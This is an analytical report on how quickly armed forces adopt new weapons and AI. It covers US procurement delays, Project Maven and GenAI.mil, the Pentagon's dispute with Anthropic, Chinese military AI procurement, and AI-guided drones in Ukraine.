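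Ding and Dafoe's forecast of the timing is weaker than their argument about industry. They write that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its main military effects could take until around the 2050s, some 40 years after the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. One technology can't establish a standard delay, and they also cite evidence that the wait for economic benefits has become shorter over time. Electrification also required generators, wiring and new machines. An army that already has suitable computers and secure networks can adopt AI without building such equipment first.

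### Why complex weapons became harder to copy

A follower might try to avoid these problems by copying the leader's finished weapons. Gilli and Gilli argue that this used to work well but no longer does for the most advanced ones. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Each new part can interfere with the others, so the number of possible problems grows much faster than the number of parts. With n parts, there are

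n(n − 1) / 2

pairs. That is about 45,000 pairs for 300 parts, and 45 billion for 300,000. Most pairs of parts never affect each other, so the real number of problems is far smaller, but finding them takes a great deal of testing.

Complexity makes imitation harder partly because the imitator needs specialised factories, test sites and staff before it can use what it learns. In the Cold War, Soviet spies obtained information about how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't precise enough to produce them. Civilian industry is also less help than it used to be. Rolls-Royce could move from cars to excellent aircraft engines within a year during the First World War, but no ordinary manufacturer works to the standards required for a stealth aircraft, where three screws protruding slightly from the surface can make it visible to radar.

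The second is that much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the experience of large teams. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, so one defector could reveal only a fraction of how to build it. The United States once struggled to reproduce Fogbank, a material it had made before and needed to refurbish nuclear warheads. It had kept few records, and nearly all the people who knew the process had left. Making Fogbank again took ten years and more than $90 million.

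Gilli and Gilli test the argument by comparing Germany's imitation of *Dreadnought* with China's imitation of the American F-22 stealth fighter. Germany caught up within three to five years despite several mistakes. Its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, obstructed research on turbines, and its shipyards kept developing obsolete designs until late 1905, two years after the navy learned of the new concept. German companies could still catch up by using what they knew from other industries, such as steel and chemicals.

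China had more help in building its J-20 stealth fighter. Between 2007 and 2011, its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. It also obtained parts of a stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999, and worked with many Western aerospace companies. Yet the J-20 entered service in 2017, 12 years after the F-22, and Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the F-22 in stealth, engines and probably software. China spent some $22 billion on developing engines for its combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, and the one intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test. Gilli and Gilli estimated that the J-20 cost $100–120 million, against $143 million for the F-22. This saving of 16 to 30% is larger than the 14 to 20% they report, but still modest for a country that had copied so much.

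Critics replied that espionage isn't the only way to acquire foreign technology. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) points out that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, in which sellers may willingly help buyers set up production. Gilli and Gilli's own evidence suggests that such help has limits too. Russian experts taught Chinese workers to assemble the Su-27 fighter, but at one point the engines in China's version reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours of flight, compared with every 400 for the original. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli add that even a 0.1% chance of failure is too high for the engine of a single-engine fighter.

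Copying foreign technology can be very useful to a military even if the copies don't match the best weapons. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to absorbing foreign technology, though it agrees that advanced systems are hard to copy. An air force with many good fighters may also be more dangerous than one with a few excellent ones.

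China has also improved since 2019. J-20s have flown with the more powerful WS-15 engine, according to National Security Journal. Tollast and Watling (2026), in *Winning Without Technological Advantage*, write that China now produces some classes of weapon that have no direct equivalent even in the United States, such as a satellite that can move other satellites out of their orbits. Gilli and Gilli argued only that China couldn't catch up cheaply and quickly by copying. But the slowness of copying protects a leader less when its rival can invent its own weapons.

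AI models are much easier to copy than fighter jets. The J-20 entered service 12 years after the F-22, while Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. A copied jet engine may fail because of a tiny manufacturing error, but a copy of a model's weights works exactly like the original. Gilli and Gilli's argument applies better to weapons that contain AI. To put a model in a drone, engineers have to make it work with the sensors, radio and flight controls, then test it against an enemy's jamming. Gilli and Gilli expect this to take the same kind of trial and error as earlier weapons did.

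AI could also make other weapons easier to copy. Gilli and Gilli wrote in 2019 that machine learning could only complement human creativity and intuition in engineering. AI agents now do a large share of the programming at leading AI companies, and software causes most delays in advanced weapons. A follower with good coding agents might therefore catch up faster in flight software than China did with the J-20, though it would still have to build and test the engines.

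### Few cases and a choice of analogy

Horowitz chose cases that differ in cost and in the reorganisation they require, which is better than choosing them by speed of spread. But all of them are major innovations, so the book can't show why others failed. Organisational capacity is also hard to measure in advance. The Yale review argues that it is easy to conclude that a country had the capacity to adopt an innovation simply because it succeeded. Gilli and Gilli tried to test the theory on terrorist groups' adoption of suicide bombing. In their exchange, published by H-Diplo/ISSF, Horowitz objected that group size was not an appropriate test. If the two sides can't agree on a measure, the theory is difficult to disprove.

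The theory also explains whether a country can adopt a weapon better than whether it wants to. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite being one of the world's poorest countries, because its government wanted them badly enough. This fits the statistical finding that countries adopt weapons sooner when they are at war or have well-armed neighbours.

Gilli and Gilli's comparison may depend on their choice of a stealth fighter. Horowitz calls stealth an outlier that has been harder to copy than any other military technology of the past few hundred years. Gilli and Gilli themselves note that China paid more attention to missiles than to military aircraft during the Cold War. By 2014, USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* named missiles as one of the few areas in which China's own applied research was good enough for modern weapons. A study of missiles might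 have found much faster progress.

Historians can find it hard to tell which side had the better technology, even with full access to the records. Tollast and Watling describe how historians disagree about Operation Goodwood, a failed British-led attempt to break through German lines in Normandy in 1944. One historian thinks German ground weapons were generally superior, while another finds no overall German technical edge. Allied soldiers feared the German MG42 machine gun, which fired 25 rounds a second, but a later analysis found it only slightly better than the British Bren gun because its barrel needed changing so often. How long a first mover kept its advantage is therefore less certain than when its rivals acquired the same weapon.

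AI probably resembles electricity in some uses and a single weapon in others. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz agrees that the most transformative uses lie in organising and coordinating forces. These would affect thousands of people's jobs, as electrification did, and differences in adoption could matter more than a few months' lead in models. A model that breaks into enemy networks is more like a submarine, because a small team of specialists can use it without changing how the rest of the armed forces work. A short lead in models therefore matters more for this kind of use.

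## How fast the US military buys weapons and deploys AI

The Pentagon took about seven months to get more than half of its roughly 3 million people to try a chatbot, but it usually takes more than a decade to field a new aircraft or missile. American forces get AI both as office software and as part of weapons, so no single figure describes how long adoption takes.

### The ordinary pace

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviews the costliest American weapon programmes every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 programmes with a total planned cost of over $2.4 trillion. Major programmes are now expected to take an average of just over 12 years to deliver their first usable capability. GAO's figure a year earlier was almost 12 years, up 18 months from the year before.

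A first usable capability typically means that some units have the new system and can operate and maintain it. The 43 major programmes that have reached this stage took 11 years on average, and 17 that have not yet reached it are expected to take almost 12 and a half. The second average may be optimistic because it leaves out six programmes, most of them badly delayed, that have yet to set a new delivery date. Eight others have also postponed tests or production decisions without moving their delivery dates.

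These figures understate the adoption lag because they start when the programme begins rather than when the technology appears, and they end before most units have the weapon. However, they cover the most expensive programmes, which are probably slower than most. A weapon that reaches its first units this year after 12 years began development in 2014, three years before researchers introduced the transformer.

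Much of the delay starts with the requirements. Before engineers have designed a weapon, officials have usually set what it must do, what it will cost and when it will arrive. As the contractor works through a series of milestones, officials judge progress against the original plan, even if the threat or the technology has since changed.

Budgets make the plan harder to change. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), the Pentagon has to secure funding years before it fully understands whether a programme makes sense. Officials then have a reason to sign large contracts early and spend quickly, so that another programme doesn't take the money. When costs rise, they buy fewer weapons, drop features or accept faulty equipment years late. The forces then have to keep old equipment running, which uses up money that could have been spent on fixing the new programmes. Leading companies,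 by contrast, review their plans for a product at least every six months and hold back most of the funding until they have validated the design of a basic version.

Testing adds time even when a programme starts quickly. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the example of the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter. The US Navy awarded the contract in 2012 to meet an urgent need, and the aircraft first flew a year later. It then went through six more years of development and testing before the Navy could use it in operations. The Navy decided to retire it in 2024.

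Software can be just as slow if officials run the programme like a hardware project. The Space Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on new control software for GPS satellites, then cancelled it in April 2026. GAO had warned in 2019 that the programme wasn't using feedback from the people who would operate the system, so unsolved problems were piling up.

### Faster routes

The Pentagon has a rapid pathway for prototypes and early production, which programmes are supposed to complete within five years. It works best for technology that is already mature. The F-15EX fighter used mature technology and reached full-rate production in time. But 18 of the 40 programmes that entered the pathway between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology, and GAO found that these programmes often finished with nothing ready to field.

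A separate pathway for software matters more for AI. Programmes that use it write shorter requirements, agree with users on what to build and release working versions repeatedly. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it the preferred route for all software in weapons. The pathway should let the Navy improve a ship's software without waiting for a new ship, though the software still has to run on the computers and sensors already aboard.

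Small purchases can go faster still. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for a cheap attack drone called LUCAS. American forces were flying it in combat less than a year later. The company had reverse-engineered Iran's Shahed drone, so it started from a design that had already worked in war.

Moving this fast is harder on a large scale. The Biden administration launched the Replicator initiative in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By its deadline in August 2025, Replicator had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each.

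### Project Maven

Project Maven provides the longest record of AI in the US military. The Pentagon began it in 2017, and for most of its history it relied on computer vision, which recognises objects in images. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in the project, and Google chose not to renew its contract. Palantir, an American software company, makes the current version, the Maven Smart System, which recently added frontier language models.

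According to an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images, the military could process fewer than 100 targets a day without AI. Computer vision raised the number to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000.

These gains didn't translate directly into strikes. In the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces hit more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day, only 7% of the 5,000 a day they could process. Something else, such as the supply of aircraft and munitions or the time commanders took to approve strikes, must have limited the campaign. The comparison is rough because 5,000 may be a peak rate, and the official who gave that figure works for an agency with an interest in Maven's success.

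Maven took about nine years to get from its launch to a campaign on this scale. The language model probably accounts for very little of that time, because Palantir could add Claude to a system that already had data feeds and trained users who had some trust in the system. A military may therefore take a long time to adopt its first AI system of a given kind, but much less time to adopt each better model within that system.

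### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial chatbots, spread much faster than Maven. The department opened it in December 2025 to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, initially with only Google's Gemini. It had 1.5 million users by June 20, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). On July 2, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million.

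The military adopted the portal quickly once it opened, but that was about three years after commercial chatbots reached the public. The number of users also shows little about how much they use it, because someone who tried Gemini once in January may count the same as someone who works with it every day.

Much of the known use is office work, such as drafting reports to Congress. To go further, the department has set up a team to redesign how particular units work. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that this team has been streamlining work for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. Redesigning a unit's work is slower than opening accounts because the team must first learn what the unit does.

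ChatGPT's arrival on the portal shows how long it can take to add a model that civilians already have. Officials said in December 2025 that it would soon follow Gemini, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, but it took more than eight months:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since February 9 |
|---|---|---|
| February 9 | The press reports the plan to add ChatGPT | 0 |
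| June 16 | OpenAI promises it for early July | 127 |
| August 31 | ChatGPT goes live, along with xAI's Grok | 203 |

OpenAI said ChatGPT would debut on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived about eight weeks after that, following what Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, describes as months of security testing. The figure in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to...*, is the number of people who could use the new models, not the number who did.

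The age of the model on August 31 depends on which one OpenAI supplied. GPT-5.5, released in April, would have been about four months old, and GPT-5.6 Sol about two. A model that was already public on February 9 would have been at least 203 days old.

The military version also had fewer features at first. According to Vincent, it started with chat, files, projects and customised assistants, and the department planned to add others later. This version is cleared only for sensitive but unclassified information, so planners can't use it for secret operations.

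The delay for later updates matters more than the delay for the first version. Suppose a company releases a better model every 90 days. Civilians who always use the latest one have a model that is 45 days old on average. If the department takes 30 days to clear each release, its staff use a model that is 75 days old on average. If it takes 203 days, the average age is 248 days. That 203-day wait is nearly as long as the average gap of seven months between American and Chinese models. Later updates should take less time to clear than the first version, because the department has already approved the system that runs them.

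### The 30-day target and Memorandum 11

The Pentagon's own target is much shorter. In an AI strategy issued in January 2026, Hegseth told the department's AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be available within 30 days of their public release. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes this as a requirement to deploy the models within that time. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) describes a weaker rule, under which vendors must be able to deliver that quickly and the department must make this a main criterion when it buys models in future.

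The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, extends the push for speed to the intelligence agencies. It calls for agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay", but sets no 30-day limit. It gave them 120 days, until October 3, to change their purchasing procedures so they could quickly adopt new models from several vendors. The stated aim is to close the gap between what the public can use and what national security staff can use.

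Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a move from putting governance first to putting speed first. That fairly describes the memorandum's emphasis, but some provisions could slow deployment. Agencies must ensure that no company can significantly change an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A new version of a model is a significant change, so the government has to approve it. Agencies had until October 3 to submit standard methods for testing AI, so they could finish speeding up their purchases before they had agreed on how to test what they bought.

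The available evidence on compliance is discouraging. ChatGPT wasn't on GenAI.mil until August 31, so no model that OpenAI released between January and July, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could have reached the portal's users within 30 days. This evidence is incomplete, because the department may have used OpenAI's models on other systems, and Google may have updated Gemini much faster. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) notes that Hegseth also ordered monthly reports on how quickly the department's priority AI projects deploy. Publishing those reports would settle whether the department is complying.

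Earlier orders give some reason for doubt. In its January strategy, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, gave the armed services 30 days to hand over catalogues of their data. Its first order to keep such catalogues came in May 2021. Forecast International notes that the January strategy was the department's third on AI in about four years.

### Replacing Anthropic's models

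The department's dispute with Anthropic offers some evidence of how fast it can switch AI models. Anthropic wanted contract terms to prevent the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. Defense One (2026) reported that the January strategy gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every new contract for AI services.

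Around the start of March, the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its staff to remove the company's products from all national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in late August a federal judge ruled that the department had acted illegally.

How hard it is to switch models depends on how the military uses them. On a chatbot portal, a user can choose another model from a menu if the department has approved one. GenAI.mil had Gemini throughout, but ChatGPT and Grok arrived only about six months after the order against Anthropic. In Maven, engineers would have to connect a replacement to the existing software and check that it handles targets as well as Claude did. If it didn't, the military could lose part of the increase from 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. American forces were using Claude in strikes on Iran at about the time of the order, so removing it overnight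 would have been risky.

Memorandum 11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but lets them keep a supplier for up to a year where national security requires it. This suggests officials think a replacement could take that long. An order to remove a model is therefore poor evidence that anyone has removed it. Switching time would be best measured up to the date the last system stopped using Claude.

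The dispute also shows that a country's armed forces can lose access to one of its best models for reasons unrelated to technical skill. Relying on several vendors reduces the damage, but the department then has to test and maintain connections to more models.

### Barriers inside the Pentagon

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed soldiers, officials and people in the defence industry about what slows AI adoption. The study sorts the obstacles into eight groups: technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units and human oversight. Autonomous drones are its main example, so its points about batteries and factories don't apply to chatbots. It doesn't measure how much delay each obstacle causes, so it is more useful for explaining how adoption fails than for deciding which obstacle matters most.

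Some delays have nothing to do with technology. The Army began developing a new fitness test in 2013 and didn't settle on the final version until 2025.

The Army's attempt to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones shows how a military can officially adopt a technology without really using it. In Iraq in 2006, pairing helicopters with drones raised mission success rates from 80% to as much as 95%, according to a brigade commander. In 2014, the Army began pairing Apaches with the Shadow, an ageing surveillance drone that took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that the helicopters could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war.

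The Army nevertheless kept the programme going until 2025. Officers had few ways to report that it wasn't working, and the Army rewarded those who persisted. Steckler's squadron won a prize in 2021 partly for its commitment to the pairing. Figures for GenAI.mil could be misleading in a similar way, because senior officials are urging people to use it, and a unit under pressure may sign everyone up without changing how it works.

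**Talent.** The Pentagon lost about 8% of its civilian workforce in 2025. GAO found that most of the weapon programmes it surveyed had staffing problems and that most hadn't replaced the people who left. The Army has a scheme to train AI specialists, but its graduates have had worse promotion prospects than other soldiers. Hegseth has ended Pentagon funding for students at many leading technical universities. Memorandum 11 orders new training, special pay and a reserve of outside experts. These measures will take time to help, and a reserve in Washington won't give each battalion someone who can tell when a model is wrong.

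Replicator had no budget of its own because its leaders wanted to avoid new bureaucracy. Its money came through the armed services, which insisted on their usual contracts. A committee of officers from across the services chose the drones, and separate offices then managed the Switchblade's aircraft and its munition. The Pentagon has since put each group of related weapons under a single executive and abolished its slow process for approving requirements. These changes should help with Replicator's problems. But abolishing the old process also removed a way of telling companies what the military needs, and a single office can still be slow. One office has run the F-35 fighter since 2001, and the programme finished its original development more than a decade late.

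**Data.** In 2024, the manager of an Army AI project said the Army's data was scattered and unlabelled. The Navy was saving only a tiny share of what its warships' sensors recorded. A general chatbot can do useful work without this data, but a model needs it to recognise a particular submarine. Better commercial models will therefore help some military users immediately, but will hardly help those whose tasks depend on military data.

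### From access to a different way of fighting

An armed force can have access to AI without using it regularly, and can use it regularly without changing how it fights. American forces have made the most progress on access. Judging by GenAI.mil's user count, many people have at least tried a chatbot, and some staff rely on Maven's AI for an important part of their work in war. Hegseth's much more ambitious strategy calls for the military to reinvent how it operates instead of adding AI to existing routines.

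Steckler argues that this hasn't happened yet. AI made the air campaign against Iran faster and larger, but American forces fought in a familiar way: people chose the targets, and aircraft and missiles struck them. The extra strikes did not bring strategic success. Even the drones that use AI most heavily need human pilots for much of their work.

The rules on using force can matter more than the quality of an AI model, because waiting for human approval limits how much time faster software can save. Pilots reported waiting about five minutes for permission to attack in Iraq in the early 2000s, but up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Suppose AI cuts the time needed to find and identify a target from ten minutes to one. With a five-minute wait for approval, the total time falls by 60%, from 15 minutes to six. With an hour's wait, it falls by only 13%, from 70 minutes to 61.

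Those rules may change. Memorandum 11 gave the department until September 3 to revise its main policy on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the revision could radically change the American approach (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). Removing human approval would save time but also remove a chance to catch mistakes. The US military is investigating a strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab that killed more than 175 children and teachers. Steckler doesn't say that AI contributed to the strike.

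A major war would probably speed up adoption. Steckler expects Congress and the Pentagon to drop many political and procedural obstacles if the country's survival were at stake. But they couldn't quickly train large numbers of operators or rewrite doctrine, so much would depend on what the forces had already learned to use. American manufacturers would also still depend on Chinese parts for many drones.

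### Speed and testing

One argument for moving faster is that, as GAO notes, every month of delay leaves soldiers with older and less capable equipment. In Iraq, the Pentagon took years to answer urgent requests for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, and hundreds of soldiers and marines died as a result. Delay is especially wasteful with AI, because a model can fall well behind the best models during a long review. Many uses of AI are also easy to reverse. If a chatbot fills in a travel form badly, the user can correct it and go back to the old method.

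Speed can backfire when failure has serious consequences or is hard to notice. The Switchblade went through only limited testing, and it performed poorly in Ukraine because it wasn't ready for Russian jamming. Service members may also refuse to use a system they don't trust. In 2024, while the Navy was fighting Houthi forces off Yemen, a warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of doubts about relying on it in combat.

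Testing can therefore speed up adoption even though it delays release. In a hypothetical case without testing, 30% of ships install an update at once and the rest wait a year to see how it performs, so the average wait is 8.4 months. If two months of testing persuade 90% to install it as soon as it is ready, and the rest still wait a further year, the average falls to 3.2 months. Testing slows adoption if nearly all ships would have installed the update anyway. If 95% would do so immediately, the average wait without testing is only 0.6 months. The example shows why a chatbot for office work and software for a warship's defences need different amounts of testing.

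The Pentagon has not made that distinction in its budget. In May 2025, it ordered cuts of nearly 74% to the staff and 80% to the budget of its operational testing office. This office oversees tests of weapons in realistic combat conditions, where hidden failures can kill the people using them. Memorandum 11 orders new testing methods and a test range for AI, but the range depends on funding from Congress. Until the Pentagon rebuilds its capacity to test, it may be able to deliver AI to combat units faster than it can show them that the AI is reliable.

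## How fast China and the armies fighting in Ukraine adopt AI

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish much less about their programmes than the Pentagon does, so most of the evidence on how they adopt AI comes from their notices seeking suppliers. The war in Ukraine provides better evidence of AI in use, though many of the figures come from the two governments fighting it.

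### China's procurement notices

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology identified 343 AI-related PLA contracts in a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), also from the center, reports 2,857 for 2023 and 2024. The difference between the two counts doesn't measure growth, because they drew on different collections of documents. A fairer comparison is between May to December 2023 and the same months of 2024. The number of awards rose by 20%, from 1,039 to 1,249, and their total value rose by 12.5%.

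Most of the contracts are small. The 2,090 notices that give a value add up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, almost three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and most of these companies were founded after 2010. But 11 of the top 15 winners were state-owned firms or research institutes with old military ties. The count leaves out secret contracts, so the true totals are almost certainly higher.

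*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 of the PLA's AI-related requests for bids from the same two years. The PLA asked for software to detect American ships and submarines, combine data from many sensors, support targeting and generate deepfakes. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Many requests gave the supplier only three to six months to deliver.

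Some notices name the AI models or chips the PLA wants. These examples come from McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, and from a congressional investigation that IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes:

| Date | What the PLA asked for |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips |
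| October 2024 | Z.ai's GLM models for a military office network |
| March 2025 | A cyber training system that works with DeepSeek and can carry out "intelligent attack" |
| May 2025 | 16 Nvidia H100s for research using DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen |
| August 2025 | A DeepSeek system for translation, writing documents, analysing flight paths and comparing images |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command system that can run both DeepSeek and Qwen |

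The March 2025 request came about two months after DeepSeek released R1, so at least some PLA units respond quickly to new models. But a request doesn't show that a supplier delivered a working system or that anyone used it. The congressional investigators didn't identify a live operation in which the PLA used DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found that dozens of procurement documents named DeepSeek over six months, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. They call adoption "nascent".

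Some PLA researchers think that R1 is too big for small autonomous vehicles, and that a more compact DeepSeek model reasons less well and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. Others worry about unreliable performance when a network is under stress.

A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that military researchers had trained their own systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Recorded Future (2025) judged it very likely that the PLA and the Chinese defence industry had adapted foreign and domestic models for intelligence work.

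### Doctrine and exercises

Chinese doctrine describes modernisation as a progression from machinery to networks and data, and then to "intelligentized" warfare, which uses AI in command, targeting and logistics. Xi Jinping made this a major priority in 2020, according to *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a study by the American think tank the Institute for the Study of War (ISW). In 2021, the PLA identified drone swarms as an area in which it could overtake the United States. Varma's *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (2026) reports that Xi told the Politburo on July 30, 2026 that the armed forces should "gradually build an intelligent military system". The word "gradually" suggests that he doesn't expect to finish soon.

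Chinese state television has shown several tests. On January 20, 2026, it reported that a single soldier could control more than 200 drones, based on a trial by a military university (Rediff, *One operator, 200 drones*, 2026). Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026) describes a naval exercise shown earlier that month, in which sailors defended against waves of attack drones. In March, the PLA demonstrated Atlas, a swarm system that picked out a command vehicle from several similar targets and struck it. Army Recognition's *China's New Atlas Drone Swarm System Demonstrates How Algorithm-Driven Warfare Becomes Operational* treats this as a move towards operational use, but the demonstration took place on a test range.

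One Atlas command vehicle can coordinate 96 drones, less than half as many as the soldier did in the university trial. The two systems may have different purposes, but armed forces often find it harder to build dependable equipment than to run a successful trial. State television has little reason to broadcast failures, so these demonstrations are better evidence of what the PLA is trying to do than of what its units can do.

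### Whether state direction makes China faster

Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure* summarises the CSET researchers' argument that China has a structural advantage in speed. The government uses subsidies and tax breaks to get technology companies to adapt civilian products for the military, which avoids the long procurement cycles common in the West. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers care more about using AI across the economy than about reaching human-level AI first. If Ding and Dafoe are right that armed forces depend on civilian skills to use a general-purpose technology, this focus on civilian use should eventually help the PLA too.

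The large number of private suppliers and the short deadlines support the claim. But Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons, and they think many of the projects were prototypes. Comparing a six-month software trial with the 12 years a major American weapon takes would be misleading. The Pentagon can also buy small systems quickly, as it did with the LUCAS drone. And many of the PLA's requests exclude companies less than three years old, which rules out some promising AI start-ups.

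The PLA's command system may prevent it from making good use of what it buys. For *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) interviewed military personnel from the United States, Japan, India and other countries who had dealt directly with the PLA. They concluded that pairing each commander with a political commissar could slow the PLA's decisions in combat. They also expect the PLA to struggle with targets it hasn't planned for. Maven helps American forces with this kind of targeting, so the PLA may not yet have gained the same benefit from AI.

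Since 2022, Xi has expelled more than 100 senior officials and left the top military commission with two members instead of seven. ISW argues that officers now take a serious risk if they depart from official policy. Such officers have little reason to report that a favoured AI system doesn't work. But the leadership's distrust of officers also increases demand for AI, because PLA leaders hope that decision-support software will make up for officers' weak judgment. The PLA may therefore buy such software early but take a long time to find out whether it helps.

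Poor data is another obstacle. PLA doctrine treats networking as the stage before AI, and the PLA is still building its networks. It has asked suppliers for ways to move data between different networks. Jones and colleagues also describe corruption, including fabricated maintenance records and training certificates. Even a good model will give wrong answers if it uses those records to predict which ships are ready for war.

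Dependence on foreign chips probably hinders early use less than it hinders wide use. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. But running an existing model for a small group takes few chips. At one byte per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in the May 2025 request fits in the memory of a single H100, and the laboratory asked for 16. The PLA can also use Chinese chips. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that a Jamestown Foundation analyst who studied several hundred tenders saw a shift towards Huawei's chips. Reuters couldn't confirm the shift, but found PLA affiliates seeking and using them.

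Public sources aren't enough to determine whether China adopts AI faster than the United States. They don't show how many PLA units use it, how well it works, or how often a trial leads to routine use. Researchers can estimate how soon the PLA asks for a new model, but not how long it takes to adopt one.

### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, cheap drones spread before AI did. A soldier steers a first-person-view (FPV) drone by watching video from its camera. According to Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council, these drones appeared at the front in 2023, when artillery shells were scarce, and now cause 60% of the Russian army's losses. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI-Guided Drones Revolutionize Modern Warfare* (2024) reported that Ukraine expected to make 2 million of them in 2024. By 2026, its industry could make more than 8 million a year.

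Both sides responded with jamming, which cuts the radio link between drone and pilot. Euromaidan Press quotes Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, as saying that the percentage of drones that hit their targets keeps falling. AI guidance is one solution. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* describes how the pilot chooses a target, and software on the drone recognises it and steers the last several hundred metres. The drone can then hit it even if the pilot loses contact.

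ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* dates early tests on both sides. Trench Art, a publication on the war, dates the first large-scale use of AI guidance on Ukrainian FPVs to 2025. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports a Russian strike on Kyiv with autonomously guided drones. Together they give this timetable:

| Technology | Early stage | Later stage | Time between |
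|---|---|---|---|
| AI guidance on Ukrainian FPVs | Demonstration, March 2024 | Large-scale use begins, 2025 | 9–21 months |
| Russia's Tyuvik attack drone | First tests, June 2024 | Serial production, May 2025 | 11 months |
| Autonomous guidance on Russian long-range drones | Development begins, 2023 | Strike on Kyiv, December 2026 | 3–4 years |

Each side took about one or two years to get a simple AI-guided drone from a demonstration or test to production or large-scale use. The rows cover different stages, so they don't show which side is faster, and Russia may have used the long-range technology before the strike on Kyiv. Countering jamming took longer. Jamming systems were already in use in 2023, and AI guidance became a large-scale answer to them about two years later. Ukraine extended AI guidance to longer-range, fixed-wing drones in 2026.

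*Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, states that units use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets, and that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-enabled drones. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have such technology, so evidently some still lack it. The number of systems shows little about how many missions use them, since one popular guidance module could be used on more missions than all the others combined.

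An advantage in long-range drones can shrink quickly. Russia sharply increased its use of jet-powered drones in 2026 because they are faster and harder to intercept than propeller-driven ones. In mid-November, Ukraine's prime minister warned that Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered drones that month (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*). Owl Insight later counted 6,421 long-range drones of all kinds in Russia's night attacks, and 44% of them, or about 2,800, had jet engines (Owl Insight, 2026, *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*).

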